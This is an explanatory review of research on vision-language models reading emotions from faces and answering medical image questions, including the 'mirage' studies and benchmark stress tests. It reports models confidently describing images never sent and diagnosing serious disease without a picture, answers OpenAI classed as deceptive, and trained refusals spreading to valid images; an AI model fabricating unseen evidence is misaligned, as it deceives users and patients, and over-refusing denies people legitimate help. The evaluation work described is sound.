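The evidence in both studies suggests that GPT-4V fails at recognising micro-expressions. Lian and colleagues measured 14.6% on the CASME II dataset, below the 18.3% expected from random guessing. Lu and colleagues describe GPT-4V as very weak on samples from the same dataset and unable to understand the differences between frames, yet their abstract claims high accuracy in "micro-expression detection". That claim could in principle be true, because detecting that a micro-expression occurred is easier than naming the emotion, but the body of the paper contains no detection score.

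Lian and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's poor performance on micro-expressions to a lack of specialised knowledge. They gave the model only the frame in which each micro-expression peaked, and it tended to choose the labels closest to a neutral face, "tense" and "repression". A single frame can hold enough information, since one supervised system designed for such frames reached 65.0% on CASME II.

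Both studies tested GPT-4V, which OpenAI has since retired, so their results are now historical. Later work has concentrated on ordinary expressions, and it is still unclear whether the models of 2026 can read micro-expressions.

### Newer models on posed faces

Some newer models recognise emotion about as well as people do when actors pose clear expressions. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* reports tests of three models on NimStim, a set of 672 photographs of 43 actors. GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%, according to EMHIC Global's summary of the study, *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* GPT-4o and Gemini matched human performance overall. Accuracy did not differ significantly by the actor's sex or race. Fear was the hardest emotion, and the models mistook it for surprise in 36% to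 52% of cases.

In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025), GPT-4o averaged 90% on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which shows only the eyes, compared with 71% for people. The test has been public for more than two decades, so the model may have seen the answers in training. On a newer version with faces of several races, GPT-4o scored 83% and people 62%. Its lead was about the same on both versions, which makes it less likely that memorisation explains the whole result. Although GPT-4o beat the average person, the paper concludes that groups of people do better than AI.

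Accuracy falls sharply on harder material. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, from August 2026, compares several models on four collections of acted expressions. Average accuracy was about 74% on the two easiest collections, 44% on RAVDESS and 36% on CREMA-D. All the vision-language models were biased towards "happy" and recognised happy faces best, while some had an F1 score of zero for fear, disgust or anger. A model with this bias can have a respectable overall score and still fail to detect that a customer is upset.

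Smaller open models had shown a similar weakness a year earlier. In *An Evaluation of a Visual Question Answering Strategy* (2025), the best of them, a version of PaliGemma, averaged 63% when every image was given equal weight, but 51% when every emotion was given equal weight. The second figure is lower because the common emotions were also easier to recognise. On RAF-DB, the models rarely identified disgust or fear.

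*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports overall accuracy above 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and below 25% for both GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 37% on one emotion and under 3% on each of the other seven, although guessing among eight labels would give about 12.5%. Scores this far below guessing suggest that the model often gave no usable answer, so they probably don't measure its skill. The paper attributes most of the errors to blurry images. OpenAI's limits on judging people from their faces, which date back to GPT-4V, could also have contributed.

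Technical faults can produce equally strange scores. In an early run of a small industry test by AIMultiple, models called directly scored 51% to 63%, while models called through an intermediary service, OpenRouter, scored 7% to 21%. AIMultiple now repeats the test without images to check that the models receive them when they are included. Including the images raised every model's score by 37 to 64 percentage points. Claude Fable 5 scored zero without images because it refused to guess, so its accuracy with them must lie between 37% and 64%. The test has only 70 images, which adds an uncertainty of about 12 points either way.

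### Forty emotions and four experts

Most of these tests offer seven or eight emotion labels and accept one answer. *EmoNet-Face* (2025) introduced a more detailed test, in which four psychology experts rated each of 2,500 computer-generated portraits for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 (absent) to 7. A few general-purpose models agreed moderately with the experts, but many agreed much less. The benchmark's own fine-tuned model did much better.

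Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* that much of that failure came from how the answers were collected. The original zero-shot prompt required exactly 25 emotions for every face. A model that would otherwise have named three had to add 22 more, and each addition counted against it if the experts had scored that emotion 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts no better than chance with this prompt. Its agreement rose to 0.432, on the measure described below, with a second prompt that set no number of emotions and included worked examples.

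That measure is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O(i, j) / Σ (i − j)² E(i, j)

Here O(i, j) is the share of portraits that one rater scores i and the other scores j, and E(i, j) is the share expected by chance. A disagreement between 0 and 7 counts 49 times as much as one between 6 and 7.

The experts agreed only weakly with each other (kappa of 0.20 across all 40 emotions), so Hallmen and colleagues focused on the five emotions the experts rated most consistently: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude. They tested eleven open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They asked one yes-or-no question per emotion, rather than requesting a written list, and read the probability the model assigned to "yes", much as Pirogov did with deepfakes. The table shows how well each rater agreed with an individual expert on those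 five emotions.

| Rater | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Random ratings | 0.008 |
| Eleven open models, written answers | 0.425 |
| A second expert | 0.468 |
| Eleven open models, probability of "yes" | 0.553 |
| The benchmark's fine-tuned model (smaller version) | 0.555 |
| The average of three other experts | 0.563 |

Asking about one emotion at a time produced roughly half of the improvement, and reading the probability produced the rest. With both changes, all eleven models agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did, though only one was significantly better than the average of three experts. Anger was the only emotion for which the models' average agreement with an expert was lower than the agreement between two experts, and the difference was slight.

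This strongly demonstrates that a test can understate what a model has picked up from a face, but the advantage over a second expert is less certain. Hallmen and colleagues converted probabilities into ratings from 0 to 7 by matching them to the distribution of the experts' ratings, using portraits outside the half being scored. Without this step, the improvement shrank from 0.128 to 0.021, and only two models significantly beat the second expert. The method also helped much less with real photographs. On 2,052 pictures of people posing six expressions, it raised average accuracy by three percentage points and made two models worse.

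### Scenes from films and daily life

*Emotional capabilities evaluation of multimodal large language model* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Acta Psychologica Sinica*) used two-person conversations from 15 Chinese-language films, which give faces a context that portraits lack. For each line of dialogue, 36 people chose up to three of 16 emotions to describe what the speaker felt or how the listener would react. They read the dialogue and saw three stills per line, along with the location and the characters' relationship, but did not watch the film itself. The study did not designate any answer as correct.

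The team then measured how closely each model's answers followed the viewers'. GPT-4V received the stills, the dialogue or both. In the table of rank correlations, "basic" covers amusement, anger, sadness and surprise, and "complex" covers the other twelve emotions, such as doubt and contempt.

| What GPT-4V received | Speaker, basic | Speaker, complex | Listener, basic | Listener, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
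| Stills only | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Dialogue only | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

The first row does not prove that GPT-4V misread the faces, because the viewers always had the dialogue and their judgements depended partly on it, while the model had only the stills. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that the images interfered with recognising basic emotions. But adding the stills to the dialogue raised that correlation from 0.42 to 0.48 rather than lowering it, and the difference was too small to be significant.

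The study gives no score for a single viewer, which would be the natural comparison, but it reports a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.98 for the 36 viewers together. If the team calculated this across viewers in the usual way, two viewers would correlate at about 0.58 on average, and one viewer at about 0.75 with the average of the rest. This estimate is rough, partly because the models' figures are rank correlations, but it suggests that GPT-4V, at 0.48, was further from the group than a typical viewer.

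The models also weighted some emotions differently from the viewers. With stills and dialogue, GPT-4V gave more weight to the speaker's doubt (an average probability of 0.11, against 0.06 for the viewers) and less to anger (0.07 against 0.11). It also underestimated how often a listener would be surprised (0.05 against 0.13). Claude 3 Haiku gave confusion about twice the viewers' weight and almost never chose triumph. Its answers correlated much less well with the viewers' than GPT-4V's did. Zhou and colleagues infer from this that technical design matters more than the amount of training data, but comparing a few closed models can't establish that, because the models differ in both. The study appeared in November 2025, when its models were already old.

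GPT-4V agreed more closely with human observers in a larger study of social scenes covered by PsyPost. More than 2,200 people rated social features of images and video clips on a sliding scale, and GPT-4V's ratings, averaged over five runs, correlated with theirs at 0.79. For the clips, it received eight frames and the transcribed dialogue. The correlation may be higher partly because some social features are probably easier to see than a character's feelings.

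People also judge emotion from body movement and tone of voice. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* tested three Gemini models on each separately and found a bias towards positive emotions. This resembles the bias towards "happy" on faces, but these expressions were also acted, and the models had to choose from a fixed list.

### What a correct answer means

An actor's instructions, a panel's ratings and a viewer's choice don't measure what a person felt. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on whether faces reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people scowl when angry, or smile when happy, more often than chance would predict. But people often feel an emotion without making the expected face, and often make that face for other reasons, such as scowling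 in concentration. The links also vary with culture, situation and the individual, so a face alone is a poor basis for deciding what a person feels.

The problem would remain even if a model identified every facial expression correctly. In an invented example, people are angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowl in 30 of those. They also scowl in 45 (5%) of the other 900 moments. A model that reports anger whenever it detects a scowl would be right in 30 of 75 cases (40%) and would miss 70 of the 100 angry moments.

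Posed tests hide this weakness because they make the link between face and label more reliable than it is in everyday life. An actor asked to look afraid makes the face that people associate with fear, so a model can score well by recognising that convention. GPT-4o's 86% on NimStim is therefore good evidence that it can recognise a conventional fearful face, apart from its confusion of fear with surprise, but weak evidence that it could tell whether someone who wasn't posing was afraid.

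Some researchers are less pessimistic than Barrett and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues chose their 16 emotions partly because of work by Cowen and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide. This is evidence that expressions are not arbitrary. But the context of an expression does not directly measure what a person feels, and a real pattern across many people can still be too weak to show what one person feels.

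A different reply is that a test doesn't have to measure feelings. Hallmen and colleagues state that their ratings record how observers perceive an expression, and their portraits were computer-generated, so there were no real feelings for the experts to misjudge. *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes* takes a similar approach to scenes, prompting three models to "pretend to be a human subject" and rate their reaction. Predicting how people will respond to an image is a legitimate goal, for example when a photographer is choosing a portrait or a blind person asks how a face in a picture comes across.

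This reply seems right, but it limits what a good score can support. Showing that a model agrees with observers requires a human comparison on the same images, which only some of these studies provide. Even then, agreement can't justify a claim about what someone feels, which is what an employer wants to know when asking whether an interviewee is nervous, or a teacher when asking whether a pupil is bored. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

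## Answers given without the image

On the Japanese board examination, o3's score fell by only five percentage points when the researchers repeated the test without the images. A study that skips this step can't show how much of a model's score comes from the images rather than the text.

### How the text gives the answer away

*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a question from the Polish board examination for specialists. Candidates see a CT scan of an injured head and must identify which of five statements about the condition is false. Four describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. The fifth attributes the bleeding to torn veins on the inner side of that membrane, which cause a different kind of bleed. Anyone who knows both conditions can identify the false statement without seeing the scan.

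The team collected 286 such questions with images, each with five options, and sorted them by how much the image mattered. On the 140 questions that depend mainly on the image, GPT-5.6-sol scored 73.6% with the image and 54.3% without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. With reasoning switched off, it scored 72.1% with the image and 42.9% without it, so reasoning added about 11 points when the model had only text and 1.5 points when it also had the image.

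A patient's history can also be enough for a diagnosis without the image, as it usually was in the Calgary test of GPT-4V on skin conditions. Without a history, a model can still name the disease most often associated with that kind of image.

The answer options also leak information about the correct answer. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 configurations of open models on multiple-choice questions from six medical collections, leaving out different parts of each question. Guessing would score roughly 20%.

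| What the models received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

Exam writers often make the correct option longer and more specific than the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite wrong options in 306 questions with this flaw to make the options more even, and the models' accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often, which suggests that length had influenced their choices. The rewriting may also have made those options more plausible, so length may not explain the whole drop.

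Whole datasets also have patterns, such as stock phrasings that tend to go with one answer. The questions themselves may also have been in a model's training data, which is called contamination. Either could explain why Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two benchmarks when the prompt named the dataset. Pokrywka and colleagues found little sign of contamination in the Polish questions, but to save money they checked the small GPT-5.4-nano instead of GPT-5.6-sol.

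Researchers had already found this problem in visual question answering, where models answer questions about ordinary photographs. According to the unsigned essay *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026), Agrawal et al. analysed it in 2016, and Goyal et al. reported in 2017 that a model that ignored the picture could answer 67% of yes-or-no questions and 27% of open ones correctly.

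### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested how newer models behave when the image is missing. They coined the term "mirage reasoning" for when a model describes an image it was never given and reasons from that description. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an input it did receive.

The Phantom-0 test has 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates and paintings. Researchers sent the questions to the models without the images and didn't tell them that anything was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. All the frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered confidently more than 60% of the time on average.

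Models can give very specific answers without seeing an image. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on the left side of a brain, gave the number on a Texas licence plate and said there were 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The judge checked replies only for a statement that the image was missing or for signs of doubt. A reply that declined to give a diagnosis for safety reasons, without mentioning the image, could therefore count as a mirage. The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models answered confidently 90% to 100% of the time. Replies from the same companies' chat websites mentioned the missing image more often than replies from the programming interfaces did, until the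 prompt stated that there was one attachment.

OpenAI had published a much lower figure for a similar failure in its GPT-5 system card in August 2025. It had rewarded the model in training for admitting when it could not do a task, including when an image was missing, and then tested it with questions about charts that had been removed. OpenAI classed 9% of the answers from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 87% for o3. The questions, instructions and grading differ from those of Phantom-0, so the figures don't contradict each other, but neither is a fixed property of the model. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a similar effect of training in open models. The share of answers based on blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models also began to refuse some questions with valid images.

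### Invented diseases

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image that they had not attached: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common single answers, but answers naming a disease together outnumbered them. The model often diagnosed serious conditions, such as melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

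The prompt encouraged this by stating that one image was attached and asking for a "final diagnosis". People who write that about a mole usually fear that something is wrong. The result shows how Gemini 3 Pro responds to such a request without an image. It doesn't show that the model leans towards disease to the same degree when it has a real picture. Still, a patient whose upload fails without an error message could receive a diagnosis of melanoma based on no photograph.

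### The mirage score

To find out how much of a benchmark result survives without pictures, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks twice, once with the images or video frames and once without. They define the mirage score as

accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models averaged 70% to 80%, and individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. The prompts named the dataset, told the models to base their answers on the image, and required them to choose an option on the multiple-choice benchmarks. This gave the models little opportunity to respond that the image was missing. The setup fairly tests how many questions can be answered from the text alone, but it doesn't measure how readily a model would invent an image for an ordinary user.

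The mirage score also includes luck. If a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the images and flips a coin without them, its mirage score is 50 / 80, or 62.5%, even though it got nothing from the text. This matters for VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, because the team used its 430 yes-or-no questions. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies removes most of the problem:

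(accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

Asadi and colleagues published enough counts to calculate both versions for three models on three benchmarks. Random guessing would score 20% on MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions), which have five options per question, and 25% on MMMU-Pro, which has four in this version of the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Right without images | Accuracy with images | Mirage score | Chance subtracted |
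|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (1,042 questions) | GPT-5.1 | 456 (43.8%) | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 468 (44.9%) | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 335 (32.1%) | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (2,000) | GPT-5.1 | 877 (43.9%) | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 984 (49.2%) | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 758 (37.9%) | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro (1,730) | GPT-5.1 | 829 (47.9%) | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
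| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 858 (49.6%) | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 772 (44.6%) | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The adjusted figures are lower but still large, especially for MMMU-Pro, whose designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

The counts also contradict one of the paper's main claims, that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. The counts and the claim may come from different runs. Even where the claim holds, it means little for yes-or-no questions, because guessing scores about 50% and images can then add at most about 50 points.

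Asadi and colleagues also report that medical benchmarks were consistently the most susceptible. The three models in the table, however, have an average mirage score of about 63% on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and 64% on MMMU-Pro. Claude Opus 4.5, the fourth model, has no published counts, but even a score of 100% would raise a benchmark's average to only about 73%.

### Blank images and refusals

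Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) had found a similar pattern a few months earlier in a smaller Italian study, *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* Following image-removal tests by Gu et al. at Microsoft Research, they chose 60 questions from an Italian state medical examination that they judged explicitly required the image. They then replaced each image with a blank placeholder and ran every model ten times.

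| Model | Real image | Blank image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |

Felizzi and colleagues take the large drop in GPT-4o's score as the strongest evidence of visual grounding, meaning that its answers depend on the image. But they also report that the score fell mainly because GPT-4o refused to answer. In one case, given a blank placeholder instead of a picture from inside the bowel, it replied that it could not deduce anything from the image. That was the right response, but it shows only that GPT-4o detected the blank, not that it used the real pictures better than Gemini, which scored about the same with them.

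Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly named the viewing plane of a spine scan it had not been given, and cited vertebrae as evidence. When a pair of brain scans was missing, it invented bright and dark areas that led it to the wrong answer.

The sample is only 60 questions, so Gemini's drop of 2.4 points amounts to fewer than two of them. The team acknowledges that it did not check whether the exam was in the models' training data, and that a blank image is a cruder test than a picture of a different disease.

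A larger audit of chest X-rays shows more clearly why a score without images can mislead. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether particular findings were present. Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B had similar overall accuracy with the X-rays (68.8% and 65.0%), and both models used the images. Without the X-rays, Gemma declined every question about a finding, while Qwen kept 64% of its correct answers. Qwen would therefore seem to depend on the image much less than Gemma if the models were judged only by their answers without it.

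The team also replaced every X-ray with the same picture of random noise. Both of these models and MedGemma 1.5 then answered "no" whenever they answered at all. Of the questions they had answered correctly with the X-ray, they still got between 25% and 41% right, all of them questions whose correct answer was "no". Some correct answers given without the image are therefore only a model's default answer.

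### Told to guess

Some benchmark designers screen out weak questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with silently leaving out the image. When they added a sentence to GPT-5.1's instructions saying that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess and a written reason, its accuracy fell on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better without the warning in 23, worse in five and equally well in two, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

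The researchers infer that the model works in two modes. They suggest that it draws on hidden patterns when it responds as if an image were present, but not when it is told to guess. That is possible, but the experiment covered only one model, and the added sentence changed several things at once. A model told to guess may simply work less thoroughly on the problem. It is safer to conclude that asking a model to guess can underestimate how many questions it can answer from text.

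In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside two open models. They argue that "mirage" covers two separate failures. The model may answer from patterns in the text without representing a picture, or it may form a false picture internally and answer as if it had seen it. They counted an answer as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. Simple probes on the models' internal vectors could separate these answers from the others, most clearly on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain little text to reason from, and less clearly on MedXpertQA.

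The label is rough, because a model that reads an X-ray correctly may give the same answer it would have guessed without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesise the two mechanisms but have not tested whether either causes the behaviour. If they are right, removing clues from the text would fix only the first failure.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters that cannot process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a very large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On a private set of test questions, the model beat every frontier vision-language model in the comparison and outscored the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that described X-rays convincingly.

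This is strong evidence that ReXVQA's wording gives away many answers. A private test set prevents a model from memorising the questions, but it doesn't help if the private questions follow the same patterns as the public ones. The comparison with radiologists was also uneven, because the model had been trained on 100,000 examples of the benchmark's phrasing and they had not. The result doesn't show that the frontier models got their scores in the same way, since nobody had fine-tuned them on those patterns for the test.

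The chest X-ray audit included a text-only model without such training, and it did much worse. MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% on all 2,548 yes-or-no questions, ahead of two models that received the X-rays. Answering "no" every time would have scored 52.0%. The model scored 91.8% on one group of questions, but the finding was present in every case in that group, and the model answered "yes" to nearly all of them. On the questions that needed the image, its balanced accuracy was 53.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best vision-language model scored 63.4%, so Lotfinia and colleagues had evidence that the image helped, though modestly.

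### Cleaning a benchmark with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for repairing existing benchmarks. Each model in the comparison first answers every question without the image. The researchers then delete every question that at least one model got right and run all the models on the rest with the images. They can also train a text-only model to find more guessable questions, but they left this optional step out of their demonstration.

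B-Clean deleted about three-quarters of each benchmark when the candidate models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows their accuracy with images before and after this deletion.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
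| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the benchmarks. On MedXpertQA-MM, the gaps were too small to mean much (0.4 points before and 2.0 after). On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from leading by eight points to trailing by about one, which suggests that some of its lead came from text.

B-Clean also deletes questions that models answer correctly by luck, so the cleaned scores aren't a measure of the models' true visual ability. Even if a benchmark's text gave no clues to the answers, and three models guessed among five options, about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³) would get at least one correct guess, and B-Clean would delete them. With ten models, it would delete 89%.

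The counts suggest that luck played a large part on MicroVQA. If the three models' successes without images had been independent, about 219 questions would have survived, and 240 did. If any good model could have answered a large core of the questions from the text, the successes would have overlapped much more, and more questions would have survived. The models may instead have picked up different clues. The overlap was clearer on the other benchmarks. On MedXpertQA-MM, 514 questions survived against an expected 354, and on MMMU-Pro, 428 survived against an expected 251.

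The surviving questions are also an odd selection, since all three models got every one of them wrong without the image. The text of some questions suggests a wrong answer, so a model that combines text and image sensibly will do badly on them. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. With 240 questions, the 95% interval is about 11% to 20%, so this result alone is borderline evidence that the text is misleading.

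Wang and colleagues' cleaned subset gives stronger evidence. They selected its 1,000 questions by a different procedure, which included repairing some options and screening for difficulty and dependence on the image. Open models scored 5.2% from the text alone, far below chance. They scored 28.5% from the image and options, and 26.6% when they also received the question. Adding the question seems to have made the task no easier and perhaps a little harder. Wang and colleagues also sorted 70 errors by main cause. The largest group, 29, came from problems with the question or its data. Filtering for questions that models get wrong can therefore collect faulty questions along with hard ones.

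B-Clean can discard questions on which the image helped, because one model's lucky guess is enough to delete a question that the other two models could answer only with the image. GPT-5.1 got about 641 MicroVQA questions right with images, 185 more than without them. Only 37 of its correct answers are in the cleaned set, so the deleted questions account for roughly 148 of that gain of 185.

A more careful version would run each question several times without the image, shuffle the options between runs, and delete only the questions that models answer correctly more often than chance. Another approach is to write questions whose text doesn't hint at the answer. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) did this for CT and MRI, and without the images, models' accuracy on its multiple-choice questions fell to the 25% expected from guessing.

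### What the results say about vision

Asadi and colleagues say they are not claiming that models never use images or that every high score is invalid. They did not identify the internal cause of mirages, and they warn that B-Clean's scores are relative to the models used for the cleaning. Readers could easily miss these limits because the paper's title calls visual understanding an illusion.

In his response, *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus goes further and treats the paper as support for the view that current models cannot understand the visual world. He opens with the chest X-ray result, but that result came from a text-only model trained on the benchmark's answers. It is therefore evidence about the benchmark, not about models that can process images.

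The cleaned version of MMMU-Pro is evidence against the strongest reading, that the models ignore the images. B-Clean had removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly without images, so all three had scored zero without images on the 428 questions that remained. With images, they scored between 67% and 73%. In a second run without images they would probably guess some answers correctly, but luck could not bring them near 67%, so they must have used the images. The lower scores on MedXpertQA-MM, 39% to 52%, are also well above chance.

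*AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* argues, more convincingly, that the results mainly expose weak benchmarks. It also predicts that the problem will get worse, because a model that knows more medicine can answer more questions without the image. The results on the Japanese board examination fit this prediction, since newer models did much better without the images than older ones had. The results in *Mirage* fit it less well, because Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the three models with images on all three benchmarks, and the least accurate without them.

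## Answers that change when the question or the image is altered

Besides removing the image, researchers can reorder the options, rephrase the question or swap one patient's X-ray for another's to find out what a model's answer depends on. In such a stress test, they alter one thing and compare the new answer with the old one. The answer should stay the same if "Is there a fracture?" is rephrased as "Does this X-ray show a fracture?", but it should change if an X-ray of a healthy wrist is replaced with one of a broken wrist.

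A good stress test includes alterations that should change the answer as well as alterations that shouldn't. A program that always answers "no" gives the same answer when someone rephrases the question, but it also answers "no" when the image is changed to show a broken wrist. Researchers should also repeat some questions with nothing altered, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt. Without that baseline, they can't tell how many of the changed answers are due to the alteration.

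### Journal questions with and without the images

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran six stress tests at Microsoft Research, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combines one or more images with a short text about the case. The figures below come from the October 2025 preprint and may differ from those in the version *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026.

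The team began by removing the images from 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 JAMA questions.

| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

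GPT-5 lost 13 points on the NEJM questions but fewer than four on the JAMA questions, so a high JAMA score is weak evidence that it can read images. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study judged that most JAMA questions could be solved from the text, while the NEJM questions demanded a lot of both vision and reasoning.

Models can answer many of the NEJM questions without the image, so the team picked out 175 that clinicians agreed required it. The text of these questions is often just "What is the diagnosis?" followed by five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on them with the images and 37.7% without. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also scored about 37% to 38% without the images. On the larger set of 743 questions, GPT-5 got 99 more right with the images than without. If that set includes all 175 questions, they account for 50 of the 99.

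With 175 questions, a score of 37.7% is too far above 20% to be luck. The models may have memorised some of the questions, many of which are online, or the options may have hinted at the answer. But the models also had to guess, because the prompt allowed them to reply only with an option. The result is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the questions than of a model responding as if it could see the image.

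GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it often refused to choose an answer. Refusals probably also explain much of its 30-point fall on the full NEJM set, although its score hardly changed on JAMA, where the text was usually enough. Gu and colleagues suggest that refusing may be the more appropriate response when an essential image is missing. But GPT-4o didn't always refuse. In one example they published, it diagnosed a bleed around the brain without any scan, when the correct answer was a malformation at the base of the skull.

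### Changing the options

The team then altered the answer options for the same 175 questions. It shuffled the options, or kept the correct answer and replaced some of the wrong ones (the distractors) with options from unrelated questions. In another version, it replaced one distractor with the word "Unknown". The table shows the effect on GPT-5.

| Change to the options | With images | Without images |
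|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| New order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| One distractor becomes "Unknown" | 71.7% | 42.9% |
| One distractor replaced | 69.7% | 33.1% |
| Two replaced | 73.7% | 29.2% |
| Three replaced | 86.3% | 24.3% |
| All four replaced | 90.9% | 20.0% |

The evidence from shuffling the answer options is weak. After the shuffle, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right without the images and eight more right with them. Gu and colleagues read the fall as a sign that the model relied on the position of the answers. They suggest that the rise reflects either chance or less interference from the distractors when the model has the image. But both changes could be chance. They also say that accuracy without images dropped in all models, but o4-mini's stayed at 33.7%. They report only total scores, which can hide many changes in individual answers.

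Replacing the distractors had a much clearer effect. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell step by step to 20%, the chance level, and the other models that had been guessing successfully ended between 17% and 20%. So their earlier success depended on the original set of options. The models may have matched familiar options to questions in their training data. Or they may have exploited a pattern in the options, since question writers tend to choose distractors that resemble the right answer. The test can't separate the two explanations, because replacing the distractors removes both kinds of clue.

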